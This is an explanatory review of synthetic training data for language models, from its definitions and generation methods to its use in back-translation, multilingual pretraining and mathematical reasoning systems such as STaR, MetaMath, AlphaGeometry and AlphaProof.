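# Synthetic data in AI training: its uses from translation to agents, and the questions of scale, quality, oversight and self-improvement

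## What synthetic training data is and how it is made

Synthetic training data is text, code, problems, judgments or recorded interactions that a program or model produces for a model to train on. Most of it now goes into large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). *Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) defines it as artificial data that mimics the patterns of real-world data but comes from algorithms, generative models or simulations instead of directly from people. *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, a state law, defines synthetic data generation more narrowly, as a process that uses seed data (existing examples) to produce artificial data resembling it. A program that composes sums from random numbers has no seed data, but researchers would still call its output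 synthetic.

The word "synthetic" describes where data came from, not how good it is. Generated data can be more accurate than scraped data, as when a generated sum has the correct answer and a scraped forum post has a wrong one.

It is hard to find out how much synthetic data goes into a commercial model. Providers in the European Union now publish training summaries on a common form, the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 confirms that the company used synthetic text and images, some of them from Anthropic models that are not on the market, but gives no amounts. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), an outside evaluation, criticizes the summary for not listing the models that generated the data. Developers of open models publish more. According to the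 *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens while preparing a 20-trillion-token training mix. If all of them went in, about two fifths of the mix was synthetic.

### Why developers want it

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 to 1,000 trillion, and projected that language models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The date is uncertain, and the group has already revised it once. In 2022 they expected high-quality text to run out by 2024, but they changed the forecast after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages can outperform curated collections and that models can train on the same text several times without much loss.

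Developers also use synthetic data because expert-written examples are expensive and because it gives them more control over what the data contains. A developer who wants more Basque, more contract law or harder algebra can generate it, whereas a web crawl collects only what people have published. Liu and colleagues add privacy as a reason, since artificial patient records need not describe any real patient, although a generator can memorise private records and reproduce pieces of them.

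Synthetic data is also used for tasks that nobody has written down, where there is no human data to replace. People rarely keep a step-by-step log when they look up a fact, run a calculation and correct a mistake, but an assistant needs thousands of such logs to learn to operate software.

### The three stages of training

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model reads trillions of tokens and learns to predict each from those before it. Developers add synthetic documents to the rest of this text. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which describes a model from the chip company NVIDIA, reports an experiment in which adding synthetic legal text to the pretraining of a smaller model raised its average score on a stand-in for LegalBench, a legal reasoning test, from 64.6 to 74.7.

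Fine-tuning continues the training on chosen examples, each typically a request paired with a good response. The mathematics hardly changes, but there is far less data, so each example has more influence on the model.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks instead of copying text. A program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers must supply the tasks and scoring, which they package as environments, software in which a model can act and see results. For *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), developers built environments for mathematics, competitive coding, search, software engineering and tool use, among others. The model's attempts are also synthetic data.

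The boundaries between training stages are not fixed. Some developers insert a "mid-training" stage, as in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026). *It's All Training* (2026) replaces the whole sequence with a single stage on a wholly synthetic corpus. Its model has only 600 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is tiny by current standards, so it is more a counterexample to the three-stage picture than a recipe for large models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, found that synthetic data is effective in the later stages, but it found no definitive evidence that such data can fully make up for a shortage of real text in pretraining.

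### Ways of making it

A rule-based program or a simulator can produce examples whose answers are known in advance. To teach a model to read charts, researchers turn a table into a chart with a plotting library and keep the table as the correct answer, so the labels are right by construction. However, the charts are limited to the fonts and layouts that the library offers, and a model trained on them may do poorly on a photographed page.

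In rephrasing, a model rewrites a real document in another form, such as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. The facts come from the source, so the model needs little stored knowledge and can be small. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes a 486-billion-token dataset generated by a model with only 1.7 billion parameters. The model can still drop a qualification or change a date when it rewrites.

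In free generation, the model works from a prompt that specifies topic, format and audience, without a source document. All the claims in the text, true or false, therefore come from the model's memory. A model given the same prompt a thousand times also tends to return much the same text, so developers vary the prompt, for instance by drawing required words at random from a list or by assigning the model a different persona each time.

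When answers are easy to check, a developer can sample several from the generator and keep only those that pass, which is called rejection sampling. The checker may be a verifier, which applies a rule such as whether the final number matches or the code passes its tests, or an LLM judge, a language model that scores the output. Judgments can also be training data, as in AI feedback, where a model writes the preference labels that people used to write.

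Finally, a model can act in an environment while software records the trajectory: its actions, what it observed after each, and how the attempt ended. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. One model invents a user who asks whether to take an umbrella to Leiden at the weekend. Another calls a weather tool, reads that rain is forecast for Saturday, and answers. A verifier then checks that the call was well formed and that the answer fits the forecast. The forecast is also simulated, so a perfectly consistent trajectory can still teach a model nothing about how a real weather service fails.

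Real pipelines mix these methods, but nearly all of them generate data, check it, filter it, and then train a model on what remains. The trained model can then generate the next round of data. Repeating this loop without fresh real data risks model collapse, in which successive models gradually lose the rarer parts of the original data.

### Learning from a stronger model or from oneself

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. A developer with full access to the teacher can train the student to match its probabilities for every next token. If the teacher gives "seven" 70 per cent and "eight" 20 per cent, the student learns both figures. Most commercial models return only text, so the student can learn only from the one token the teacher wrote at each position. Distillation then becomes ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's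 answers.

Training on a teacher's text and training on the student's own text can use identical code, but they differ in where any new ability could come from. A teacher can pass on things the student does not know, although van Duijn and colleagues note that small students sometimes learn more from a weaker teacher's short explanations than from a frontier model's long ones. A model's own unfiltered samples contain no such information. If a model fine-tunes on text drawn from exactly its current probabilities, the updates to its parameters average zero, because the samples already match its predictions.

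Selecting which of a model's outputs to train on adds information from whatever does the selecting. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time and a verifier discards the failures. Each correct solution's share of the data doubles, and training moves the model toward those solutions. However, van Duijn and colleagues cite measurable gains, up to a point, from repeated self-distillation with no new source of data.

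Intermediate cases are common. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes the text and the teacher model grades each token, so the student is corrected on mistakes it actually makes. A model described as self-improving may also have had outside help. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) uses the term even when there are outside teachers, verifiers and reward models, provided that the loop runs without continuing human work. Judging such a result requires knowing who or what wrote the tasks, wrote the answers and decided which answers were good. The source of the data also matters legally, because the terms of most commercial models forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs.

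### A worked example

Here is a school math problem. A bakery packs 12 rolls to a bag, fills 15 bags and has 7 rolls left over. How many rolls did it bake? The answer is 187.

A generator writes ten new problems from this one. It can change the story, change the numbers, or reverse the question by asking how many bags the bakery filled if it baked 187 rolls, packed 12 to a bag and had 7 left over. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) covers several methods of this kind, which aim to widen coverage with logically equivalent variants. Each new problem needs a reference answer for the verifier to use, and the first errors enter at this step. If the generator changes 187 to 190 in the reversed problem but leaves the reference answer at 15, the problem has no solution, because taking away the 7 spare rolls leaves 183, which is not divisible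 by 12.

Next, a model writes eight solutions to each problem. The verifier keeps those whose final number matches the reference, and a last filter removes near-duplicates. With invented but plausible counts, the batch might go like this:

| Problems | Solutions sampled | Passed the verifier | Left after removing duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 easy | 48 | 42 | 12 |
| 2 harder | 16 | 8 | 6 |
| 1 very hard | 8 | 0 | 0 |
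| 1 broken | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Total: 10 | 80 | 56 | 20 |

Sampling favours problems the model can already solve. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 1 − (1 − p)⁸. This chance is over 99 per cent when p is one half, 57 per cent when p is one tenth, and about 8 per cent when p is one hundredth. Very hard problems, from which the student might have learned most, usually contribute nothing, while the easy ones supply three quarters of the solutions that pass.

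The verifier can also be wrong, because it checks only the final number. Six solutions to the broken problem reached 15.25 bags, rounded down and passed. A solution with two mistakes that cancel out would pass too, and a correct solution that ends in "fifteen" instead of "15" might fail.

Removing duplicates cuts the share of easy problems from 75 to 60 per cent. The usual tools compare wording or a numerical summary of meaning, so they can miss two solutions that use the same method for problems with different stories. A stricter setting would catch those, but it would also delete some variants that the developer made on purpose.

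The student then trains on 20 examples, two of which teach it to hide a contradiction by rounding. If the bakery problem came from a published test, the student has also trained on a rephrased test question, and Liu and colleagues warn that filters that look for matching tokens do not catch these. Training on the batch and then testing the student on held-out real problems shows directly whether the batch helped, but this is too expensive to repeat for every change in the pipeline.

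The example is distillation if a stronger model wrote the eight solutions, and training on self-generated data if the student wrote them. The table would look much the same either way, except that a stronger model would probably have solved the very hard problem.

### Four questions from 2024

Liu and colleagues reviewed the field in April 2024 and listed four directions for future work. These directions are a good basis for judging what researchers have found since.

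One open question, according to the review, was whether models would keep improving on ever more synthetic text. Small models such as Mistral and Gemma had kept improving on far more text than the standard formula for spending a training budget recommends, but the quality of synthetic text may be less consistent. The review called for scaling laws, formulas that predict results from the amount of data, and for research into the best balance between quantity and quality.

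They also wanted generators to produce better and more diverse data by letting developers control specific attributes and by drawing on specialist knowledge, so that the output respects the constraints of its field.

The third direction was scalable oversight, which means supervising models on work that people cannot easily check. Existing methods produced synthetic data by simulating debates, reflection or revisions, and studies had already found problems with simulations that were too narrow or too simple. Liu and colleagues called for simulations that cover more situations and represent them more accurately, and for ways to get targeted oversight from less data.

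The last question was whether a model can generate data "better than the data it was trained on" and so improve itself repeatedly. Early results were encouraging, but no one knew how far such improvement could go or why it worked.

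## Languages with little text, from 2015

Machine translation researchers were training on synthetic text years before large language models existed. A translation system learns from parallel text, which is sentences paired with their human translations and is scarce. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, had 4.2 million English–German pairs and 160 million German news sentences with no English translation. For Turkish and English they had only 320,000 pairs. Back-translation, their method for using the unpaired sentences, became standard.

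### Back-translation

To build a system that translates English into German, a developer first trains a German-to-English system on the real pairs, then runs it on German sentences that nobody has translated. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (Edunov et al., 2018) gives an example: "Diese gegensätzlichen Auffassungen von Fairness liegen nicht nur der politischen Debatte zugrunde." A human translator wrote that these competing principles "underlie not only the political debate". The German-to-English system produced "are not solely based on the political debate", which gets the relation backwards.

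The developer pairs the faulty English with the original German, adds these pairs to the human-translated ones, and trains the English-to-German system on all of them. Because German is the output, every sentence the system learns to produce was written by a person, even when the English input is faulty. Sennrich and colleagues expected this to make the method robust to translation errors, and it did. They tried reverse systems that differed by up to 6 points on BLEU, a 0-to-100 score for overlap with a human translation, and the final systems differed by only 0.6 to 0.7 points.

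Back-translated text produced gains that were large for the time: 2.8 to 3.4 BLEU points from English to German, 3.6 to 3.7 from German to English, and an average of 2.7 from Turkish to English. Only part of the Turkish gain came from new sentences. When Sennrich and colleagues back-translated the English half of their existing pairs, they still gained 1.7 points, apparently because the extra variety kept the system from memorising its small training set.

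They also checked whether the German was natural by looking at words that the systems had assembled from fragments and that did not appear in the parallel text. They counted a word as natural if it occurred in real German text or if a native speaker, who did not know which system had produced it, accepted it. The share of natural words rose from 74.9 to 82.5 per cent.

Edunov and colleagues compared ways for the reverse system to choose its words. Beam search looks for the most probable translation of the whole sentence. Sampling draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities, which produces stranger text. For example, the sampled translation of a sentence about fairness opens with "Mr President", probably because the training data includes European Parliament speeches. Sampling still worked better. With 5.2 million real pairs, the average score was 31.00 BLEU without synthetic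 data, 31.78 after adding 24 million beam-search pairs and 33.51 after adding 24 million sampled ones. Beam-search text is so regular that a model trained on it soon predicts it almost perfectly and learns little more from it.

With only 80,000 real pairs the order reversed. The reverse system was already so poor that the additional noise did harm, so the best recipe for German was the wrong one for a language with little data. *Generalizing Back-Translation in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports a further problem, that unrestricted sampling sometimes invents a whole unrelated sentence, and recommends restricting it to likelier words. (In the tests by Edunov and colleagues, a restriction of that kind had cost about half a point.)

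Back-translation needs plenty of real text in the target language. Many languages lack this, so developers machine-translate text into them instead, and the model being trained learns to write the language from that output. *Improving Indigenous Language Machine Translation with Synthetic Data and Language-Specific Preprocessing* (2026), for instance, describes translating Spanish image captions into Aymara and Guarani with NLLB-200, an open translation model that covers 200 languages.

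### Translating English into everything else

The same approach can supply a whole pretraining corpus. In *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025), Wang, Lu and colleagues used a small version of NLLB-200 to translate about 100 billion tokens of educational English web pages, sentence by sentence, into nine languages. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the translations and the original English, 1.7 trillion tokens in all, and tested it on reasoning and comprehension. It averaged 44.4 per cent in Swahili, against 40.6 for the next best model, and 38.7 in Welsh, against 37.1. Some of the models it beat had twice as many parameters.

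It did much worse on tests of language and local knowledge. On French grammar and vocabulary it scored 65.1 per cent, below all seven comparison models. On COPAL-ID, a set of questions written by Indonesians about cause and effect in everyday Indonesian life, it scored 48.8 per cent, about what guessing would give.

Wang and colleagues then continued training for another 90 billion tokens, half of them from ordinary web pages in the ten languages. The French score rose to 74.8 and the Indonesian score to 57.6, while the Swahili reasoning score did not change. They did no matching run on translated text alone, and the web pages also covered a wider range of subjects than the educational ones, so native wording may not account for all of the gains. Still, the native text made up less than 3 per cent of the model's total training data, and gains of nine or ten points are hard to attribute to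 a little extra training.

In July 2026, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues published a larger comparison, *MultiSynt/MT*. They translated 155 million English web documents into 36 languages, producing about 4.8 trillion tokens. They trained models of about 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, some on the translations and some on native web text from the HPLT 2.0 collection. Averaged over Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translations reached the final score of those trained on native text after 28 billion tokens, and finished about 15 per cent higher.

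That result is weaker than it sounds. The English source had passed a stricter quality filter than the native pages, and Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that this alone could explain the gain. In addition, many multilingual benchmarks are themselves translated from English, which gives an advantage to models trained on translated English.

Such benchmarks barely measure the qualities at issue in the main objection to translated data. Translated pages keep the people, places and idioms of the English original. They also have a recognisable style, which linguists call translationese, with a narrower vocabulary and sentence patterns borrowed from the source language. Idahl and colleagues found that models trained on Swedish text from three translation systems of clearly different quality had nearly identical benchmark scores. But when an LLM judge compared the fluency of free-form text in five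 languages, the models trained on better translations won more often.

In Norwegian, models trained on translated text had less local knowledge than models trained on native text. Norwegian researchers have human-written tests for both written standards of the language, including one on completing idioms and one built from the public broadcaster's quizzes. The models trained on native text scored higher on these two tests throughout training. Late in training, the models trained on translated text did better on Norwegian adaptations of two standard English tests of common sense and science.

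The evidence on fluency is mixed. The LLM judge rated the translated-data models at least as fluent as the native-data ones. In blind comparisons of paired continuations, people chose the native-data model more often in Swedish, Finnish, Dutch, Danish and Spanish, and the translated-data model more often only in Norwegian Bokmål. This is weak evidence, since there were only 482 judgments, half of them for Swedish and just 20 for Spanish. But they came from people judging their own language, so I would not let the LLM judge's ratings override them.

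The best reply to the objection is that, for most languages, developers have no equally good native text to use instead of translations. If they filtered the native web as strictly as the English source, they would have very little left. It is sensible to use both. *TransBERT* (2026) recounts a 2023 experiment in which a Basque model trained only on text translated from Spanish did almost as well as one trained on native Basque, and adding the translations to the native text helped. It is unknown whether this holds for the smallest languages. The corpus from Idahl and colleagues has 182 times as much Maltese as the largest comparable native collection and 153 times as much Irish, but they did not test whether it helps in the lowest-resource languages.

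### Generating text in the language itself

A model that knows a language can write in it directly instead of translating from English. The text can then have natural word order and local subjects, if the model has learned both. Often it has not, because it learned from the same web, which has little text in these languages.

*A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compares classifiers trained on generated examples with classifiers trained on human ones. With the best generation method for each language, those trained on generated data did 3.1 per cent worse in German and 11.53 per cent worse in Welsh. Generators are therefore weakest in languages with little text, where developers most need them. Chitale, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *UPDESH*, found that a model asked to translate into Assamese frequently wrote Bengali instead, a larger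 language with a similar script.

*BhashaKritika* (2025) reports a more hopeful result for Indian languages. Its developers trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 15 billion tokens of Indian-language web text, then continued training it either on synthetic text or on three more passes over the same web text. The model given synthetic text scored the same or slightly better, for example 0.512 against 0.509 on a test of cause and effect. But that test offers two choices per question, so both models scored close to chance, and the comparison could hardly have revealed a difference in quality.

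Dedicated translation models can partly make up for weak generators, since they are small, need little computing power and cover far more languages than most chatbots. For languages with almost no digital text, generation can start from a grammar book. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) tries this for Kalamang, Tuatschin and Mandan, with about 800 real sentence pairs per language as seed data. It compares the results with those from fine-tuning on the real pairs alone, which is the right control because a generator that has not learned Mandan may add only mistakes.

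### Local documents and local people

As in rephrasing, a generator needs less knowledge when it works from a source document, in this case a local one. Chitale and colleagues combined this method with translation to build a fine-tuning set of 9.5 million examples in 13 Indian languages and English. They translated the reasoning problems from English because they judged that mathematics and logic depend little on culture. For the rest, they had a model write questions, answers, dialogues and stories from Wikipedia pages in each language. They also collected 26,800 items on topics such as Indian festivals, food and crafts as seed data for cultural questions.

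They then fine-tuned two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 14B, on each half separately and on both together. The understanding tests measure accuracy, and the generation tests measure character overlap with reference translations and summaries:

| Fine-tuning data | Llama: understanding | Llama: generation | Phi-4: understanding | Phi-4: generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 12.7 | 56.2 | 28.6 |
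| Translated reasoning only | 41.5 | 8.2 | 56.8 | 1.8 |
| Wikipedia-based only | 48.5 | 19.7 | 59.2 | 32.0 |
| Both | 44.0 | 32.3 | 59.2 | 32.7 |

Chitale and colleagues conclude that generating data from local sources works better than plain translation, but their table does not fully support this because the two halves also contain different tasks. The Wikipedia-based half includes translation and summarisation exercises, which are the tasks in the generation tests, and the translated half includes neither. The fall to 1.8 looks more like a model losing the ability to do the task than one writing in a style influenced by English.

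The Wikipedia-based half had no clear advantage on culture either. When GPT-4o judged answers to practical questions from Indian communities, the Phi-4 model trained on that half won 52 per cent of its comparisons and the one trained on translated reasoning won 46 per cent. But the second model had the higher overall rating. The model trained on both halves did better than either.

Native speakers examined 2,000 of the generated examples in Assamese, Gujarati, Hindi, Malayalam and Punjabi. They gave the lowest mark on a three-point scale only 27 times in about 10,000 ratings, so gross failures were rare, even in Assamese. When GPT-4o rated the same examples, it agreed with the native speakers 96 to 98 per cent of the time on toxicity, which was almost absent, but only 45 to 60 per cent of the time on qualities such as fluency and whether a character stayed consistent. An LLM judge is therefore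 an unreliable filter for those qualities in these languages. Wikipedia also has gaps, since it documents city customs better than those of villages and minorities.

Personas, short descriptions of invented people, can also add local detail if developers match them to a real population. For NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-Japan*, a statistical model supplied attributes in line with Japan's official demographic and labour figures, and a language model then wrote each person's background, skills and hobbies in Japanese. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model inventing an American population without such statistics could not reproduce even the spread of ages.

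The Japanese company NTT DATA used the personas to expand 450 legal examples into more than 138,000. Fine-tuning on these raised its model's accuracy on legal questions from 15.3 to 79.3 per cent. Greco and colleagues, who work on the software behind the personas, report no comparison with 138,000 examples made without personas. The result shows that synthetic legal data in Japanese can help a great deal, but it provides little evidence of how much the matched population contributed.

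Matching a population's makeup doesn't determine how the generator portrays its members. *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026) cites findings that models assigned a nationality fall back on emotional stereotypes, and notes that most clinically validated personas come from English-speaking settings. Later filtering can also undo the match, because quality checks tend to remove rare and dialect-specific examples. For instance, a pipeline could sample elderly farmers in proportion to the census, then discard their examples for not being in standard Japanese.

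## Mathematics, from 2022

A developer needs a person or an LLM to judge a generated translation or essay. In mathematics, a verifier can often check a solution with almost no computation by comparing its short final answer with a reference. If the solution is a formal proof in a language such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of logic. A developer can therefore let a model fail thousands of times and train it only on its successes, which is why training models on their own output was more advanced in mathematics than in other subjects.

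Human-written problems for training were also scarce. GSM8K, the standard collection of grade-school word problems, has 7,473 training problems, and MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems, has 7,500.

In April 2024 Liu and colleagues wrote that generating mathematics at scale was straightforward but ensuring its correctness remained a significant challenge. Checking the final answer can miss a wrong argument that reaches the right number, and checking that a proof is valid can miss that it proves the wrong statement.

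### Keeping the solutions that reach the right answer

Language models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps, but in 2022 few datasets contained such steps. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had a model write its own. The method needs a pretrained model, about ten worked examples and a large set of questions with answers but no reasoning. The model writes reasoning and an answer for every question, and a program discards attempts with wrong answers. The researchers then fine-tune the original model on the remaining attempts, have the improved model try the questions again, and repeat until accuracy stops rising.

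This is close to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a question x with correct answer y, suppose the model writes reasoning r and answer ŷ. Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters in the average direction of

1[ŷ = y] · ∇ log p(r, ŷ | x)

The first factor is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, so wrong answers contribute nothing. The second is the ordinary fine-tuning update, which makes the written text more likely.

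The formula also shows that the loop stalls because a problem the model never solves has no effect on training. To address this, Zelikman and colleagues added a hint step, which they call rationalization. When the model fails a question, they ask it again with the correct answer marked in the prompt, and the model writes reasoning that leads to that answer. One example asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct. If the new reasoning reaches the marked answer, they add it to the training set without the hint.

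They tested the method on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1 per cent to 32 per cent after one round with hints. After 16 rounds it averaged 89.5 per cent on sums of up to five digits, against 76.3 for a model trained on 10,000 sums without reasoning. The gains were smaller on GSM8K, where training on the answers alone gave 5.8 per cent, the loop without hints 10.1 and the loop with hints 10.7. The hints added solutions for only 0.5 per cent of the GSM8K training problems, so they could hardly have made much difference.

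Zelikman and colleagues also tried the method on common-sense questions with five choices, where a random guess is right a fifth of the time. In some of the reasoning that passed the filter, the model merely stated that the answer must have the property in the question and that the chosen option had it, without explaining why. Sampling more varied attempts made things worse, because more of them reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

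*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar loop, ReST-EM, to Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. The team sampled 32 solutions to each MATH problem and kept at most ten correct ones, so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. They left out the hint step because in early trials it produced many more solutions that had the right answer but wrong reasoning. Their sampling was as random as the settings that had harmed STaR, but it still worked. A stronger model probably gets fewer answers right by luck, which could explain the difference, though neither team tested this.

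Accuracy on MATH rose by 5.94 points for a smaller PaLM 2 model and by 6.34 for the largest. Three rounds brought the largest model to 41.9 per cent, while a single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3. This difference is weak evidence for repeating the loop, since training runs vary. In another experiment, 4,000 training questions gave slightly worse results than 2,000.

Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on about 5,000 questions, using either one human-written or one model-written solution to each. Surprisingly, the model-written solutions worked better. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because those solutions are closer to what the model would write anyway. The trained model also solved more problems than the original when both could make many attempts, which is relevant to a later dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds ability or only makes existing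 ability more reliable.

### Writing new problems

ReST-EM produces new solutions but no new problems, and the second and third rounds mostly improved scores on the training set. *MetaMath* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to turn the GSM8K and MATH training problems into 395,000 examples. Some were extra solutions to the original problems, some were rephrased problems, and the rest were backward problems, which hide one number and give the answer.

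In one original problem, James buys 5 packs of beef, each weighing 4 pounds, at $5.50 a pound, and the solver must find how much he paid, which is $110. In the backward version, he buys x packs and pays $110, and the solver must find x. The answer is already known to be 5, so nobody has to solve the new problem to get a reference answer. The backward version is also certain to have a solution, whereas a problem whose numbers have been changed by a generator may not.

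Rephrasing is riskier because it can change a problem's meaning. Yu and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo solve each rephrased problem and kept those for which its answer matched the original. The model solved 76.3 per cent of the rephrased problems, against 80.7 per cent of the originals, so most rephrasings probably kept their meaning. But the filter also discards good rephrasings that the model failed to solve.

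A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 41.6 per cent on the GSM8K test after fine-tuning on the human-written GSM8K solutions, and 66.5 per cent after fine-tuning on the full MetaMath dataset. The 70-billion-parameter version reached 82.3 per cent, slightly above the 80.8 per cent of GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had generated the data. A model can therefore outscore the model that generated its training data on a test when the wrong answers have been filtered out of that data.

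New problems helped more than new solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 59.6 per cent with 80,000 extra solutions to GSM8K problems. Another 20,000 solutions raised the score by only 0.1 points. Adding 20,000 rephrased problems instead raised it by 0.4, and adding 20,000 backward problems raised it by 2.3 or 2.6, depending on the wording. Mixing in about 47,000 examples from an earlier synthetic dataset lowered accuracy.

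Yu and colleagues also measured how much the answer check contributes. They trained on 7,473 generated solutions with right answers and on the same number with wrong ones. The solutions with right answers gave a score of 52.2 per cent. Those with wrong answers gave 43.6 per cent, still slightly above the score from human solutions. One rejected solution shows how a wrong answer can still be useful for training. The problem is to find how many 4-ounce hamburgers a contestant must eat to beat last year's winner, who ate 84 ounces. The solution correctly divides 84 by 4 but gives the answer as 21 instead of 22.

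*WizardMath* (2023) changes the difficulty of problems as well as their wording. GPT-4 rewrites each seed problem over five rounds, two that make it easier and three that make it harder by adding constraints or reasoning steps. Removing duplicates and possible test questions left 418,000 problems, and GPT-4 also wrote their solutions.

They then addressed false reasoning with a step-by-step grader, known as a process reward model. GPT-4 marked each step of the student's solutions as right or wrong, and a second model learned to predict those marks. During reinforcement learning, each solution got the score of its worst step, so one with steps scored 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 got 0.2, even if its final answer was right. They multiplied that score by a rating of the problem, which was higher for harder and more clearly worded problems.

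In the latest version of the paper, the 70-billion-parameter model scores 92.8 per cent on GSM8K and 58.6 on MATH, compared with 82.3 and 26.6 for MetaMath. The step grader cannot explain the whole difference, because MetaMath's data came from a weaker generator, and Yu and colleagues had listed an earlier WizardMath of the same size at only 81.6 and 22.7. The grader was also trained on GPT-4's judgements, so it can miss the same errors that GPT-4 misses.

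### Theorems from random diagrams

AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for olympiad geometry, learned from data that a program generated without a language model or any human problems or proofs. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*.

The program first draws a random diagram, adding one point at a time so that the conditions never contradict each other. A deduction engine then derives everything it can from the diagram. It applies geometric rules, such as those for equal angles in a circle, and uses algebra to combine equations between angles, ratios and distances. For each new statement, it records the earlier statements used to derive it.

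To get a theorem, the program picks any derived statement and follows these records back to the starting conditions. Suppose the diagram contains a triangle ABC. The line through B perpendicular to AC meets AC at D, and the line through C perpendicular to AB meets AB at E. The two lines cross at H. The diagram may also contain a dozen unrelated points. Among the derived statements is that HA is perpendicular to BC. Tracing it back might give this argument:

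1. The angles at D and E are right angles, so A, E, H and D lie on one circle, and B, C, D and E lie on another.
2. The first circle makes angle HAE equal to angle HDE, and the second makes angle BDE equal to angle BCE.
3. H lies on BD, so HDE and BDE are the same angle, and HAE therefore equals BCE.
4. Triangle BCE has a right angle at E, so angle BCE and the triangle's angle at B add up to 90 degrees. So do angle HAE and the angle at B, which makes HA perpendicular to BC.

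The unrelated points never appear in this chain, so the program drops them. This leaves a problem, its conclusion and a proof that is correct by construction.

The proof needs D and E, but the problem can be stated without them, since H can be defined as the point for which BH is perpendicular to AC and CH to AB. The program therefore moves D and E from the problem into the proof, where they become auxiliary constructions, extra points that a solver must think of adding. The deduction engine cannot add such points, so the language model has to learn to do it.

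Trinh and colleagues ran the program on 100,000 processors for three days and obtained 100 million different theorems with proofs, 9 million of which used auxiliary constructions. They trained a small model of 151 million parameters on the full set, then fine-tuned it on those 9 million. To solve a problem, the model and the engine take turns, with the model suggesting a point and the engine deriving what follows, until the engine reaches the conclusion. Because the engine makes the deductions, a bad suggestion wastes time but cannot produce a false proof.

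The test was 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), none of which appeared in the synthetic data:

| Solver | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Wu's method, the previous best | 10 |
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with human-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry trained on a fifth of the data | 21 |
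| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The synthetic data thus accounts for 11 problems beyond what the engine solved alone, or 7 beyond the best human-written rules. Four of these came from the last 80 million examples. The method needs an engine that can derive nearly everything of interest from a random starting point. Even in geometry, the engine's language could express only three quarters of the IMO problems, and Trinh and colleagues expected such engines to be hard to build for other fields.

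### From ordinary problems to formal proofs

For the rest of mathematics, developers began with problems that people had already written. A model translates each problem into a formal statement, a step called autoformalization, and a prover then looks for a proof. Lean makes the proof easy to check, but it doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the original problem. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, so a model that chooses the wrong type can change a problem without causing an error message.

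Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used faulty translations instead of trying to remove them all. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a version of Google's Gemini on about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand. They then enlarged the training set with a loop like STaR's, keeping a new translation if AlphaProof could prove it equivalent to an expert's version of the same problem. The resulting translator turned about 1 million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, with multiple versions of each problem.

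On 50 representative IMO problems, experts accepted 60 per cent of the translator's statements, and only a third of those in combinatorics. Many of the 80 million statements must therefore differ in meaning from the originals. AlphaProof tried to either prove or disprove each statement, chosen at random. If a translation error makes a statement false, disproving it is still valid practice. If the error makes the statement trivial, AlphaProof soon proves it every time, and the training system selects it less often.

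The network learned only from proofs and disproofs that Lean had verified, plus human-written ones, which made up a tenth of the mix. Making the problems took about 100,000 days of processor time on Google's AI chips, and learning to solve them took 80,000.

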